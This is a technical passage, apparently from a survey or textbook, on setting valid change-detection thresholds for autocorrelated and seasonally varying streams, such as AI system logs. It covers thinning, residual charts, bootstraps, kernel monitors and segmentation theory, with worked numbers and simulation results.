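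Segmentation similarly needs a higher penalty per change when observations are autocorrelated, so it misses more small changes. In the consistency theorem of Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia for $m$-dependent records, the smallest permitted penalty per change grows roughly like $\sqrt m$. On a long record, it is about four times as large for $m=10$ as for independent observations.

### When the inflation has no limit

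The inflation factor is finite only if the autocorrelations have a finite sum. Under long-range dependence they decay too slowly for that, typically like $h^{-\beta}$ at lag $h$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The inflation then grows like $n^{1-\beta}$ with window length $n$, so longer windows make a nominal limit less reliable. Server load can show this pattern when session lengths vary enormously, with a few sessions lasting for days.

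Fractional Gaussian noise, a standard model of long-range dependence, has an inflation factor of exactly $n^{0.6}$ when $\beta=0.4$. The factor is 16 for a window of 100 observations and 251 for a window of 10,000, so the window averages cross a nominal three-sigma limit 45% and 85% of the time, respectively. The 10,000 observations estimate the mean only as precisely as 40 independent ones would, and halving the standard error takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for independent observations. Neighbouring values have a correlation of only 0.52, and a first-order autoregression with the same correlation would have an inflation factor of about 3.

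Whether the noise inflation factor is finite also depends on the kind of change being monitored. In a normal stream, the correlations of the squares fade like $h^{-2\beta}$, which has a finite sum when $\beta$ exceeds one half. With $\beta=0.6$, the inflation factor is therefore finite for a chart of the spread but not for a chart of the mean. A kernel sensitive to both has no finite long-run covariance, so the limit with weights $\omega_j$ does not apply. *Test for independence of long-range dependent time series using distance covariance* (2021) studied a closely related statistic and found that its large-sample behaviour differs markedly from that in the independent and short-range cases.

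### Checking a stream for dependence

The usual first check is a plot of the sample autocorrelations. For independent data, about 95% of them should lie within $\pm2/\sqrt n$. The plot may not reveal the correlations from the interleaved conversations described above, because they are tiny and spread over many gaps. It also doesn't show clustering of large values unless the operator plots the autocorrelations of the squared deviations too. The sample autocorrelations at gaps 1 to $n-1$ always sum to exactly $-\frac12$, so adding them all up does not estimate $\kappa$. The sum has to stop at an earlier gap, and *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence* (2025) lists accurate estimation of the long-run variance among the problems that remain difficult.

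An unnoticed change in the reference sample can look like autocorrelation. If the mean of independent observations rises by one standard deviation halfway through the sample, the sample autocorrelation is about 0.2 at every short gap. *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2014) suggests subtracting each segment's estimated mean, removing the fitted autoregression and applying a portmanteau test to what remains. This test combines the autocorrelations at several gaps to check whether the fitted model accounts for the linear dependence. A stream whose large values cluster can still pass, and subtracting too many segment means removes real slow dependence.

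Testing a single autocorrelation by shuffling the observations is exact only when the null hypothesis is full independence. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows that the error rate can be far from nominal when observations are uncorrelated but dependent. In the earlier example with variance $0.5+0.5x^2$, a nominal 5% test of the lag-one autocorrelation rejects about 38% of the time in large samples, although the true autocorrelation is zero.

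Block averages measure the inflation more directly. The operator cuts the reference sample into blocks of 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, computes the variance of the block averages, multiplies it by the block length and divides by the variance of single observations. For an autoregression with coefficient 0.8, the ratios are about 5.4, 8.6 and 9.0. Ratios that keep rising with block length suggest long-range dependence or a moving baseline, but the check does not distinguish between the two. It also misses dependence that lasts longer than the longest block. Thirty days of one-minute data contain only 43 blocks of 1,000, so the ratio for that block length has a standard error of about 22%.

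For embeddings, the operator can compute the average kernel value between observations $h$ steps apart and subtract the average for pairs that are far apart. A positive difference shows that observations $h$ steps apart are more similar than expected by chance. Adding these differences over all gaps up to a cutoff shows how much the sum of the MMD's weights has grown. Positive dependence in one coordinate can cancel negative dependence in another, so a difference of zero does not prove independence.

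The most direct check is to run the finished detector on normal data not used to calibrate it and count the alarms. The count reflects every kind of dependence that affects the detector, but this check needs a great deal of data. At an ARL of 10,080, thirty days of one-minute observations should produce about four false alarms. Seven would be unsurprising whether the true ARL were 10,080 or half that.

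## Setting valid thresholds for autocorrelated streams

An operator can remove the dependence between observations before using an ordinary detector, or keep it and set a threshold that allows for it. Both approaches replace the assumption of independence with an assumption about the dependence, and most methods also use up some data, add computing time or reduce sensitivity.

### Thinning

Thinning keeps only every $k$th observation. If the stream is $m$-dependent, meaning that stretches more than $m$ steps apart are independent, then keeping every $(m+1)$th observation leaves an exactly independent stream. Every earlier guarantee for independent data then applies.

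An autoregression is not $m$-dependent for any $m$, but its correlations soon become negligible. With a coefficient of 0.8, observations 20 steps apart have a correlation of 0.012. If only every 20th observation is retained, the best possible bettor would need about 139,000 of them to turn a stake of 1 into 10,000, compared with 18 observations of the full stream.

Thinning delays detection. When a stream with one observation per minute is thinned to every twentieth observation, one false alarm per week corresponds to an ARL of 504 retained observations. By the delay law, detecting a rise of one standard deviation then takes about 12 retained observations, or roughly 250 minutes. A CUSUM on the full stream with a suitably raised threshold takes about 166 minutes.

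When the dependence comes from turns sharing a conversation, reducing each conversation to one observation is better than thinning by position. In the earlier example of ten-turn conversations with a correlation of 0.3 between turns, taking one turn from each conversation is enough for independence, but the average of all ten turns has only 37% of a single turn's variance. However, averaging hides changes that don't affect the average, such as a wider spread within conversations.

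### Monitoring forecast errors

A residual chart fits a forecasting model to the reference sample and monitors the forecast errors. For an autoregression of order $p$, which predicts each observation from the previous $p$, the errors are

$$y_t = x_t - \sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i x_{t-i}.$$

If the model is correct, these errors are independent. But its forecasts also adjust to a change in the mean. When the mean rises by $\mu$ and stays there, the $j$th error after the change has mean $v_j\mu$, where $v_1 = 1$ and $v_j = 1-\rho_1-\dots-\rho_{\min(j-1,p)}$. With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2, a rise of 5 shifts the first error by 5, the second by 1.5 and each later one by 0.5.

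An ordinary residual chart looks for a constant shift, so it makes poor use of the large first error. The detector that Fan and colleagues published in July 2026 uses the whole pattern. For a change after observation $\tau$ and errors scaled to variance 1, its statistic is

$$\mathrm{LR}_{\tau,n}(\mu) = \sum_{t=\tau+1}^{n} v_{t-\tau}\,\mu\,(2y_t - v_{t-\tau}\,\mu),$$

maximised over $\tau$ and $\mu$. Pruning, as in segmentation, keeps the number of candidate dates down to roughly the order of $\log n$.

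The program sets the threshold by simulation. It generates many streams from the fitted model, each with its own training period, and re-estimates the coefficients for each one. It then takes the largest statistic from each stream and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those values. This threshold allows for errors in the estimated coefficients, but not for a stream that doesn't follow an autoregression with normal noise.

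In simulations by Fan and colleagues, the detector's advantage over an ordinary residual chart grew as autocorrelation strengthened. But when autocorrelation was strong and the training period was short, the detector did worse than one that ignored the dependence, because its coefficient estimates were too inaccurate. Setting the model order too low did more harm than setting it too high.

An ordinary residual chart flagged 3,100, 2,672 and 2,519 changes on the three telecommunications records, fewer than the full detector flagged on each. If the full detector's alarms are all correct, a change occurred every 200 to 300 observations on average. The training period of 1,000 observations probably contained some changes too, unless they were tightly clustered.

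### How a wrong model creates or hides changes

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8 and the model uses 0.6. The forecast errors are still positively correlated, with an inflation factor of 3.6, so averages over long windows cross a nominal three-sigma limit 11% of the time instead of 0.27%. If the model uses 0.9 instead, the errors are negatively correlated and the limit lies about six actual standard errors from the mean. False alarms almost disappear, but a shift in the mean takes about four times as many observations to reach the limit as it would with the correct coefficient.

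An unnoticed change in the reference sample has a similar effect, because it looks like autocorrelation. If the mean of independent observations rises by two standard deviations halfway through the sample, the coefficients of a fitted fifth-order autoregression add up to 0.83, so after a few steps the forecast errors show only 17% of any later shift.

Forecast errors can also change when the marginal distribution does not. If the correlation between neighbouring observations falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while each one stays standard normal, the variance of the errors rises from 0.36 to 0.84. An alarm would correctly signal a change in the dynamics, but an operator interested only in the distribution of response lengths would count it as false.

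For a text embedding with 768 coordinates, a first-order model that predicts each coordinate from the previous values of all of them has almost 590,000 coefficients. Forecasting therefore suits single measurements, or a few summaries of an embedding, much better than whole embeddings.

### Resampling blocks

Block resampling sets a threshold without a forecasting model. The operator cuts the reference sample into blocks of consecutive observations, draws blocks with replacement and joins them into artificial records. Each record keeps the dependence within blocks but loses it at the joins. The operator then runs the detector on many such records and chooses the threshold from the results. The method assumes that the reference sample is stationary, that dependence fades well within one block, and that the sample contains enough blocks to represent normal variation.

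These requirements conflict. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, the inflation factor is 9, but blocks of 10 reproduce a factor of only 5.4, so a limit meant to be crossed 0.27% of the time would be crossed about 2% of the time. Blocks of 100 reproduce a factor of 8.6, which lowers the rate to 0.34%, but a reference day of 1,440 observations has only 14 separate blocks of that length. Overlapping blocks use the data somewhat better but don't add much independent information.

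Ghoshal and Shao tested a block method for detecting a single change in distribution in a series of 200 observations. It raised too many false alarms when the correlation between neighbouring observations was 0.5, as described earlier, and too few when it was −0.5. The false alarm rates at −0.5 were 2.4% with blocks of five and 3.5% with blocks of ten, against a nominal 5%. Each test used 499 resamples and took 8 to 25 minutes on average.

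### The wild bootstrap

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton's wild bootstrap leaves the observations in order and perturbs their contributions to the MMD. It multiplies each centred feature vector by a random weight $W_t$, and the weights themselves form an autoregression:

$$W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal variables. Neighbouring observations receive similar weights, so their dependence survives in the perturbed statistic. Observations much more than $\ell$ steps apart receive nearly independent weights. Repeating the calculation with new weights gives the distribution from which to read the threshold.

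The method reuses the stored kernel values, so each repetition needs only multiplications and sums over the kernel matrix. Its theory requires a mixing condition and requires $\ell$ to grow with the length of the record, but more slowly.

Choosing $\ell$ is much like choosing a block length. Weights with $\ell = 20$ multiply the contribution of correlations at gap $h$ by $e^{-h/20}$. For a stream with a correlation of 0.875 between neighbours, like the Gibbs sampler in the earlier experiment, they give an inflation factor of 10.9 instead of 15. A nominal 5% test of the mean would then raise false alarms about 9% of the time. In Chwialkowski and colleagues' experiments, the wild bootstrap had far fewer false alarms than shuffling, whose false-alarm rate had reached 68% on the same kind of data. However, the wild bootstrap tests two finished samples, so a monitor that repeats the test after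 every observation also needs to correct for repeated testing.

### Splitting the record

Ghoshal and Shao avoid resampling altogether in their test of January 2026, which asks whether a finished record contains a change. They set aside the first and last 10% of the record. Each observation $Y_k$ in between gets the score

$$Z_k = \frac1{m_1}\sum_{i\in\text{first}} k(Y_i,Y_k) - \frac1{m_1}\sum_{j\in\text{last}} k(Y_j,Y_k),$$

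its average similarity to the $m_1$ opening observations minus its average similarity to the $m_1$ closing ones. If the distribution changes somewhere in the middle, the average score drops there by about the squared MMD. A question about whole distributions has become a question about the mean of one series.

The scores are still autocorrelated, so the test uses self-normalisation. For each candidate date, it divides the usual cumulative-sum statistic by a measure of how much the running sums vary on either side of that date. In the limit, autocorrelation scales both by the same factor, so the ratio has a known distribution that doesn't depend on the long-run variance. The operator can therefore take the threshold from a published table without choosing a block length or lag cutoff.

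The theory assumes a stationary, mixing stream under the null hypothesis. In simulations with 200 observations and autocorrelations of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, false-alarm rates were between 5.4% and 6.0%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Each test took less than 50 milliseconds. After adjusting for false alarms, the test usually had more power than the block method. Ghoshal and Shao's comparison did not include stronger autocorrelation, under which 200 observations would carry much less information.

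The design also limits which changes the test can find. A change within the opening or closing stretch contaminates the comparison. If a fault begins and ends in the middle of the record, the opening and closing stretches have the same distribution, so the scores contain noise and no information about the direction of the change. The test will probably miss such a fault.

### An online kernel monitor for dependent data

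Boniece and colleagues provide the most complete solution for a stream under continuous observation. Their monitor starts from a reference sample of $m$ observations. After $k$ more, it compares a baseline containing the first $R$ observations with the latest $w$. The comparison $U$ is the usual estimate of energy distance or squared MMD, up to its sign, and the detector is

$$D_m(k) = \max_{(R,w)}\;\frac{w^2}{m\,g}\,|U|,$$

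$$g = \left(1+\frac km\right)^{1-\beta}\left(\frac wm\right)^{\beta}\left(1+\frac wR\right)\log^{2-\beta}\left(e+\frac km\right).$$

The weight $g$ puts windows of different lengths on a comparable scale. When nothing has changed, the noise in $U$ is of order $1/w+1/R$. Dividing by $g$ removes most of this dependence on window length and leaves a factor of $(w/(m+k))^{1-\beta}$, which discounts short windows. For a window of 20 observations in a record of 2,000, this factor is 0.79 with $\beta = 0.95$ and 0.10 with $\beta = 0.5$. The logarithm raises the requirement slowly as monitoring continues, which allows monitoring to run indefinitely.

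The pairs $(R,w)$ can follow one of three schemes. The classical scheme compares the reference sample with everything observed since monitoring began. The Page scheme compares the reference sample with the latest $w$ observations, for every $w$. The full scheme compares everything before each possible change with everything after it, so the baseline also grows.

Suppose the reference sample has 500 observations, monitoring has added 1,000, and only the last 50 have changed. Only 5% of the classical scheme's recent sample has changed, which reduces the squared MMD by a factor of 400. The Page scheme can compare just those 50 with the reference sample, and the full scheme can compare them with all 1,450 earlier observations. The larger baseline lowers the noise by only about 6% in this example. When a change is gradual, that baseline also includes changed observations, and Boniece and colleagues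 suggest the Page scheme for such changes.

To save time, the method tries only window lengths that are each about 10% shorter than the last. That leaves about 65 comparisons at observation 2,000 and 80 at observation 10,000. The number of kernel values still grows with the square of the record's length, so the method suits thousands or tens of thousands of observations better than millions.

### Estimating the threshold from the reference sample

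When there is no change, the distribution of the detector's statistic depends on the long-run covariance in feature space. The monitor estimates this covariance and sets the threshold in five steps.

1. Compute all kernel values between reference observations, centre the matrix by rows and columns, and divide it by $m$. Its eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_\ell$ measure how much each feature contributes.

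2. Keep the $L$ largest eigenvalues in absolute value. The matching eigenvectors, multiplied by $\sqrt m$, give every reference observation $L$ feature scores, collected in a vector $\hat\xi_j$.

3. Add up the covariances of these scores across time, with weights that fall to zero at a cutoff $b$:

$$\hat G = \sum_{r} K\!\left(\frac rb\right)\hat\gamma(r), \qquad \hat\gamma(r) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m-r}\hat\xi_j\hat\xi_{j+r}^\top \quad (r\ge0),$$

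with $\hat\gamma(-r) = \hat\gamma(r)^\top$. The simulations use the Bartlett weights $K(u) = \max(0, 1-|u|)$.

4. Multiply $\hat G$ on both sides by the square roots of the $|\hat\lambda_\ell|$, and correct the result if sampling error has produced a negative variance.

5. Simulate random walks with this covariance, compute the limiting version of the detector along each, and record its maximum over the planned horizon. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability.

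The recommended number of features is $L = 2.5(\log m)^{4/3}$ and the recommended cutoff is $b = 5m^{1/3}$ steps, both rounded up. For $m = 500$ reference observations, this gives 29 features and a cutoff of 40 steps. The kernel matrix for a week of one-minute data takes about 0.8 gigabytes.

### What the monitor guarantees

As the reference sample grows, the probability of any false alarm within the monitoring horizon approaches the chosen level, whether the horizon is a fixed multiple of the reference sample size $m$ or infinite. This guarantee is stricter than one on the average run length (ARL), but it is asymptotic and doesn't bound the false-alarm probability for a particular $m$.

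The theorem requires the stream to have the same distribution throughout the reference period and to be weakly dependent both during and after it. Boniece and colleagues define weak dependence in terms of the random shocks that generate the stream. Replacing all shocks more than $r$ steps old with fresh ones should barely change the current observation, and the change should shrink quickly enough as $r$ grows. Many autoregressions and models of clustered volatility satisfy this condition, but processes with long-range dependence do not.

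The same result covers forecast errors from a model fitted to the reference sample, provided the kernel is bounded and further conditions hold. Those conditions become stricter as the number of fitted parameters grows. In one example, Boniece and colleagues monitored errors from models of daily US airline traffic. After the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, alarms came for cancellations on 18 March, route shares on 24 March and network structure on 26 March.

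For the full scheme, they also prove that the delay is at most of order

$$(m+k_*)^{\frac{1-\beta}{2-\beta}}\;\Delta^{-\frac{1}{2-\beta}}\;\log m,$$

where $k_*$ is the number of monitored observations before the change and $\Delta$ is the size of the change in squared MMD or energy distance. With $\beta = 0.95$, the first exponent is about 0.05, so a history ten times as long before the change raises the bound by only about 12% for a given reference sample.

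### False alarms and delay in simulation

The table shows the percentage of unchanged streams in which the monitor raised an alarm. The nominal rate is 5%, and monitoring lasts five times the length of the reference sample. The first two models have an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5. In the threshold model, the coefficient is 0.2 after a negative value and 0.6 after a positive one. In the last model, the observations are uncorrelated but their volatility clusters.

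| Reference observations | Autoregression, Laplace noise | Autoregression, heavy tails | Threshold autoregression | Clustered volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Each figure comes from 2,000 simulated streams, so its standard error is about half a percentage point. The threshold model's excess is therefore probably real but small. Results were similar when the monitor used pairs of successive observations.

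These are good results for moderate dependence. Boniece and colleagues chose the settings for $L$ and $b$ because they gave stable false-alarm rates on these representative models, so the evaluation somewhat favours their method. Strong autocorrelation would be harder to handle. With a cutoff of 40 steps, the Bartlett weights capture 97% of the inflation in the variance of a mean when the coefficient is 0.5 and 89% when it is 0.8, but less than 60% when it is 0.95. A stream that persistent needs a longer cutoff, and a longer reference sample to estimate the extra covariances.

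High dimension causes a separate problem. For the kernel in the table, Boniece and colleagues measured the effective number of features at 47 for a single measurement, 121 for two and 473 for fifty, all with 500 reference observations. Five hundred dependent observations are too few to estimate the long-run covariance of 473 features. They instead use a kernel that projects each vector onto five random directions and applies a bounded function to each projection. With this kernel, false-alarm rates were between 2.9% and 6.9% for vectors with 50 or 500 coordinates. But it detects only changes in the averages of five functions, so it achieves a usable threshold by giving up sensitivity to other kinds of change.

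The comparison of detection delays used a reference sample of 300 observations, with the change 300 observations after the sample ended. The full scheme was typically fastest, the Page scheme was close behind, and the classical scheme was slower. The full scheme was also typically faster than two detectors designed for changes in the mean, even when only the mean changed. One of those two detectors was fastest when the reference sample was 100 observations and the mean changed after 1,000 or 10,000 monitored observations. When mean, variance and autocorrelation changed together, the kernel monitor was competitive and often faster.

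All these delay comparisons set thresholds by simulating each stream's true model, which an operator would not have. They compare the statistics fairly but do not measure how errors in an estimated threshold affect delay.

### Segmentation under m-dependence

For recorded streams, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia study the kernel segmentation cost with a penalty $\beta_T$ per change, where $T$ is the length of the record. Their first theorem shows that the estimated number of changes is correct with probability approaching 1. It assumes $m$-dependence, a stationary distribution within each segment, a bounded characteristic kernel and changes of at least a fixed size. It also requires the shortest segment to grow faster than $\sqrt{T\log T}$. A second theorem, which adds an assumption about stretches of the record that contain several changes, shows that the error in each estimated change date becomes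 negligible compared with the length of the shortest segment.

The proof uses the fact that an $m$-dependent record splits into $m+1$ thinned records of independent observations. It bounds the random error in the cost of every possible segment at once. The penalty must exceed these errors, which leads to the requirement

$$\beta_T \ge 16M\sqrt{2(8m+5)\,T\log T} + 2M(1+6m),$$

where $M$ is the upper limit of the kernel, 1 for a Gaussian kernel.

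### A penalty larger than the whole cost

Take $m = 20$ and $T = 10{,}000$. Then $8m+5 = 165$ and $T\log T \approx 92{,}103$, so the required penalty is

$$16\sqrt{330\times 92{,}103} + 242 \approx 88{,}200 + 242 \approx 88{,}450.$$

With no changes, the cost of the whole record is the sum of $k(x_t,x_t)$, which is at most 10,000, minus a nonnegative quantity. Splitting the record could therefore reduce the cost by at most 10,000, but the first change would add a penalty of 88,450. The procedure would report no change for any data.

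The penalty grows like $\sqrt{T\log T}$ and the largest possible cost grows like $T$, so the penalty eventually becomes smaller than the largest possible cost. If we ignore the 242, the two are equal when $T = 256\times330\times\log T$, or at about 1.18 million observations. The problem remains even when observations are independent ($m = 0$). The required penalty at 10,000 observations is then still about 15,400, and the two are equal at about 26,000 observations.

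A penalty below the largest possible cost makes a detection possible but does not guarantee one. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation doubles halfway through the record, the best cut lowers the cost by about $0.0235\,T$. With $m = 20$, this reduction exceeds the required penalty only when the record has more than about 3.4 billion observations, or about 6,400 years of one-minute data.

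The requirement is so large because the proof separately bounds the errors in the costs of the whole segment and each of its two parts. In reality, these errors nearly cancel. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, splitting an unchanged record at a fixed date lowers the cost by only about 2.5 on average. Splitting at the best of many dates lowers it by more, but still by far less than 88,450.

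The theorem shows that kernel segmentation can find the right number of changes in a long enough record despite short-range dependence, and that a penalty of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ is sufficient for any fixed $m$. It does not give a penalty for a record of realistic length, or a false-alarm rate for the smaller penalties that people use.

### Experiments on generated and real text

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia use $\beta_T = C\sqrt{T\log T}$ with a much smaller $C$ than the theorem requires. When $m = 20$, the theorem requires $C$ to be at least 291, but 0.1 worked best on generated text. GPT-4.1 wrote 500-sentence documents on five topics, one sentence at a time, given the previous 10, 20 or 30 sentences. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia then joined pieces of these documents into records of up to 2,000 sentences.

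Segmentation became more accurate as the records grew, and the results depended little on how many sentences were in the model's input. This is encouraging evidence for the method but does not test the theorem closely. Because each sentence influences the next, dependence can extend far beyond the sentences in the input, as in an autoregression. The longest records also had segments averaging about 118 sentences, slightly less than $\sqrt{T\log T} = 123$, whereas the theorem requires segments to be much longer than this value.

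On existing text, the error measure was $P_k$, the percentage of sentence pairs a fixed distance apart that the method wrongly put in the same segment or wrongly separated. The table shows the results with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings. The last two columns show the best competing method that needs no labelled examples and, where available, the best one trained on them.

| Text | Gaussian kernel | Cosine kernel | Best unsupervised competitor | Best supervised competitor |
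|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi's synthetic documents, segments of 3–11 sentences | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 | – |
| Joined research abstracts | 15.2 | 23.5 | 29.0 | – |
| Wiki-300 | 45.4 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 34.4 |
| Wiki-50 | 50.1 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 16.5 |
| Articles on chemical elements | 34.8 | 52.2 | 42.4 | 18.4 |

The method did well on documents made by joining unrelated texts and much less well on the natural sections of encyclopedia articles. A monitoring stream is probably more like the joined texts, in which one source abruptly replaces another. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia chose $C$ using 50 labelled documents from Choi's collection and used the same values on every dataset, 0.05 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.088 for the cosine kernel. None of these experiments measured how often the method reports a change in unchanged text. An operator without labels could tune the penalty on artificial unchanged records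 made from long blocks of the reference sample.

### Mixing instead of m-dependence

Madrid Padilla, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Change Point Detection and Inference in Multivariate Non-parametric Models under Mixing Conditions*, allow dependence that fades exponentially but never ends. This covers many autoregressions, which $m$-dependence excludes. Their method estimates smooth probability densities before and after each candidate date and finds where they differ most. They derive the limiting distribution of the estimated dates, both for changes of fixed size and for changes that shrink as the record grows, and use blocks of observations to estimate the long-run variance needed.

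An operator can use that distribution to attach an approximate confidence interval to each date. But the densities must be smooth, which excludes 0/1 refusals and is an awkward fit for token counts. The amount of data needed for density estimation also grows rapidly with the number of coordinates, so the method suits a few numerical measurements but not full embeddings.

### Confidence sets for the date

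Thinning makes Hore and Ramdas's conformal confidence sets valid for an $m$-dependent record with one change. The operator applies the method to every $(m+1)$th observation. Observations that far apart are independent, so the coverage guarantee holds at any record length.

With $m = 20$, thinning a record of 10,000 observations leaves 476, and each position in the thinned record corresponds to 21 possible dates in the original. The operator can repeat the procedure from all 21 starting points, but must not intersect the resulting sets, because each one may miss the true date. The operator can instead average the 21 p-values for each date, because twice the average of several p-values is itself a valid p-value, however they depend on one another. The combined set with 95% coverage contains every date whose average exceeds 0.025.

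If $m$ is too small, the guarantee fails. When conversations are interleaved, $m$ must cover the largest number of log entries between the first and last turns of any conversation, which may leave very few observations.

### Assumptions and checks

Each check in the table can reveal a serious failure of the assumption it tests, but cannot prove that the assumption holds. If there is enough separate normal data, the operator should also run the finished detector on it.

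| Method | What the dependence must satisfy | How an operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning | Retained observations are independent, or nearly so | Plot autocorrelations of the retained values and their squares; repeat with wider spacing |
| Residual chart or the detector of Fan and colleagues | The forecasting model is correct and the training period has no change; the latter method also assumes normal noise | Test forecast errors on later normal data for correlation, clustering and heavy tails |
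| Block resampling | The stream is stationary and dependence fades within a block | Double the block length and see whether the threshold rises |
| Wild bootstrap | The stream is stationary and mixing, and $\ell$ covers the dependence | Double $\ell$ and see whether the threshold rises |
| Split test of Ghoshal and Shao | The unchanged stream is stationary and mixing | Compare block-average variances at increasing lengths; simulate streams with similar correlation and length |
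| Monitor of Boniece and colleagues | Old shocks lose their influence quickly, and the reference sample has one distribution | Segment the reference sample; vary $L$ and $b$; compare the effective number of features with $m$ |
| Segmentation theorem of Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia | Dependence ends after $m$ steps, and segments are very long | Look for similarity beyond $m$ steps; compare the required penalty with the total cost |
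| Density method of Madrid Padilla and colleagues | Dependence fades exponentially, and densities are smooth | Plot autocorrelations on a logarithmic scale; look for repeated values and spikes |
| Conformal set after thinning | Dependence ends after $m$ steps, and there is exactly one change | Trace the longest conversation or cache lifetime; segment the record for further changes |

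## Streams whose normal behaviour changes over time

Allowing for autocorrelation does not help when normal behaviour changes, because the thresholds still assume that the distribution stays the same as long as nothing is wrong. Few logs meet this assumption, because traffic peaks in office hours, users learn what to ask for, and agents with a memory learn from each other. On such a stream, a test of "no change" will eventually raise an alarm, and with enough data it will do so for differences of no practical importance.

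### Cycles, trends, drift and jumps

Normal behaviour can follow a repeating cycle, so that response lengths at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday resemble those at the same time the previous Tuesday, but not those at 3 a.m. It can follow a trend, moving steadily in one direction, as when conversations grow longer month after month. It can drift slowly, with no fixed direction or known cause. It can also change abruptly between one observation and the next, usually because of a deployment. All four kinds of change violate the usual null hypothesis of exact equality, $P = Q$. The monitor of Boniece and colleagues, for example, makes no allowance for harmless differences.

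Song describes a study that recorded, on each of 232 days, which of 96 people's phones came near each other. A scan of these records detected a change on 15 December 2004, during the university's finals week. But how surprising the scan's peak was depends on a model of ordinary day-to-day variation, including any weekly pattern.

Cycles can also hide changes. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) warns that the crest of a seasonal pattern can be mistaken for a shift in the mean, and that a real shift near a crest or trough is easy to miss. Suppose a score has standard deviation 1 and a mean that swings between −1 and 1 over each day. A reference sample pooled over whole days has mean 0, so the daily peak looks like a rise of one standard deviation. If a fault raises every score by one standard deviation, the mean at the trough rises from −1 to 0, so the faulty system matches the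 reference mean better than the healthy one does at that time of day.

### Seasonal reference samples

For a known cycle, the operator can compare each observation with earlier ones from the same phase. If the cycle has $T$ steps and $F_t$ is the marginal distribution at time $t$, the null hypothesis becomes

$$F_{t+T} = F_t \quad\text{for every } t.$$

A stream is cyclostationary if its distribution repeats from one cycle to the next. The distribution can vary in any way within a cycle. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) describes cyclostationarity as stability across cycles.

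Banerjee, Gurram and Whipps (2019), in *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes*, adapted Page's CUSUM to this null hypothesis. Their chart adds up $\log\{g_t(X_t)/f_t(X_t)\}$, where $f_t$ and $g_t$ are the normal and changed densities for the current phase, and resets the sum to zero whenever it goes negative. With threshold $\log\beta$, the average run length (ARL) is at least $\beta$. As the ARL grows, the chart achieves the smallest possible worst-case delay, which is about $\log(\mathrm{ARL})/I$, where $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the phases. These results cover any change in distribution, not only in the mean. They used the method to detect a five-kilometre run in New York from counts of Instagram posts, since the counts normally looked much the same from one Sunday to the next.

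The delay formula can be inaccurate when one cycle contains many observations. Suppose a stream has one observation per minute, and a fault raises its mean by one standard deviation, but only in the eight busiest hours of the day. The divergence is 0.5 in those hours and zero otherwise, so its average is a third of 0.5, and for an ARL of 10,080 the formula gives a delay of 55 minutes. But if the fault begins just after the busy hours end, the data show no change for 16 hours, and the real delay is about 980 minutes. The formula becomes accurate only when detection takes many cycles.

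Banerjee and colleagues assume independent observations and known densities. If the changed densities belong to a list of $M$ candidates, they run one chart for each and raise the threshold by $\log M$, which is 2.3 for ten candidates. *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (2023) develops a robust version for cases where the possible changes cannot be listed. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes*, also allow for imprecise knowledge of the distribution before the change. They design the chart for a least favourable distribution, the hardest case within the permitted range, and prove that this chart is optimal in the worst case if such a distribution exists.

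An operator who lacks the densities can replace each score with its percentile among reference scores from the same phase of the cycle. During normal operation these percentiles are roughly uniform at every hour, which removes the cycle from the marginal distribution, so the operator can then apply a monitor for dependent data. However, splitting the reference data by phase leaves a smaller sample for each comparison. Four weeks of one-minute data provide 240 scores for each of the 168 hours of the week, drawn from only four separate hours. Pooling the weekdays gives 1,200 scores from 20 separate hours for each hour of the day, but this is appropriate only if scores at that hour are distributed similarly across weekdays.

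Treating each whole cycle as one observation avoids any assumption about dependence within the cycle. Jain and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Distribution-Free Changepoint Inference for Rainfall Patterns*, reduce each year of daily rainfall at a weather station to one number, the strength of a chosen frequency. They then shuffle years on either side of each candidate date, as in Hore and Ramdas's confidence sets. The basic guarantee requires the years on each side to be exchangeable and the stations to be independent.

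For a log with a daily cycle, the same idea treats each day as a single observation, so reference data accumulates slowly. A test that ranks one new day among $n$ normal days cannot give a p-value below $1/(n+1)$. Limiting false alarms to one a year therefore takes at least 364 normal days, and few AI systems stay unchanged for that long.

### Local stationarity

Trends and drift have no period to exploit. The standard assumption for them is that the stream moves slowly enough to look stationary over short stretches. Vogt and Dette (2015), in *Detecting gradual changes in locally stationary processes*, state it for a record of $T$ observations, with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Near every rescaled time $u$ there must be a stationary stream $X_t(u)$ that satisfies

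$$\|X_{t,T} - X_t(u)\| \le \left(\left|\frac tT - u\right| + \frac1T\right)U_{t,T}(u),$$

where the random factor $U_{t,T}(u)$ has a bounded moment. The error of the stationary approximation thus grows at most in proportion to the distance in time. In a record of 10,000 observations, moving 100 steps away adds an error of about 1% of $U$. A jump violates the condition, because observations just before and just after it stay far apart however finely time is divided. Local stationarity therefore separates gradual from abrupt change, but it does not limit how far the stream may eventually go.

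Vogt and Dette estimate when a record starts to vary. Their null hypothesis for the stretch up to time $u$ is that the expected value $m_f(w)$ of each chosen function $f$ of the data is constant. They measure departures from it by

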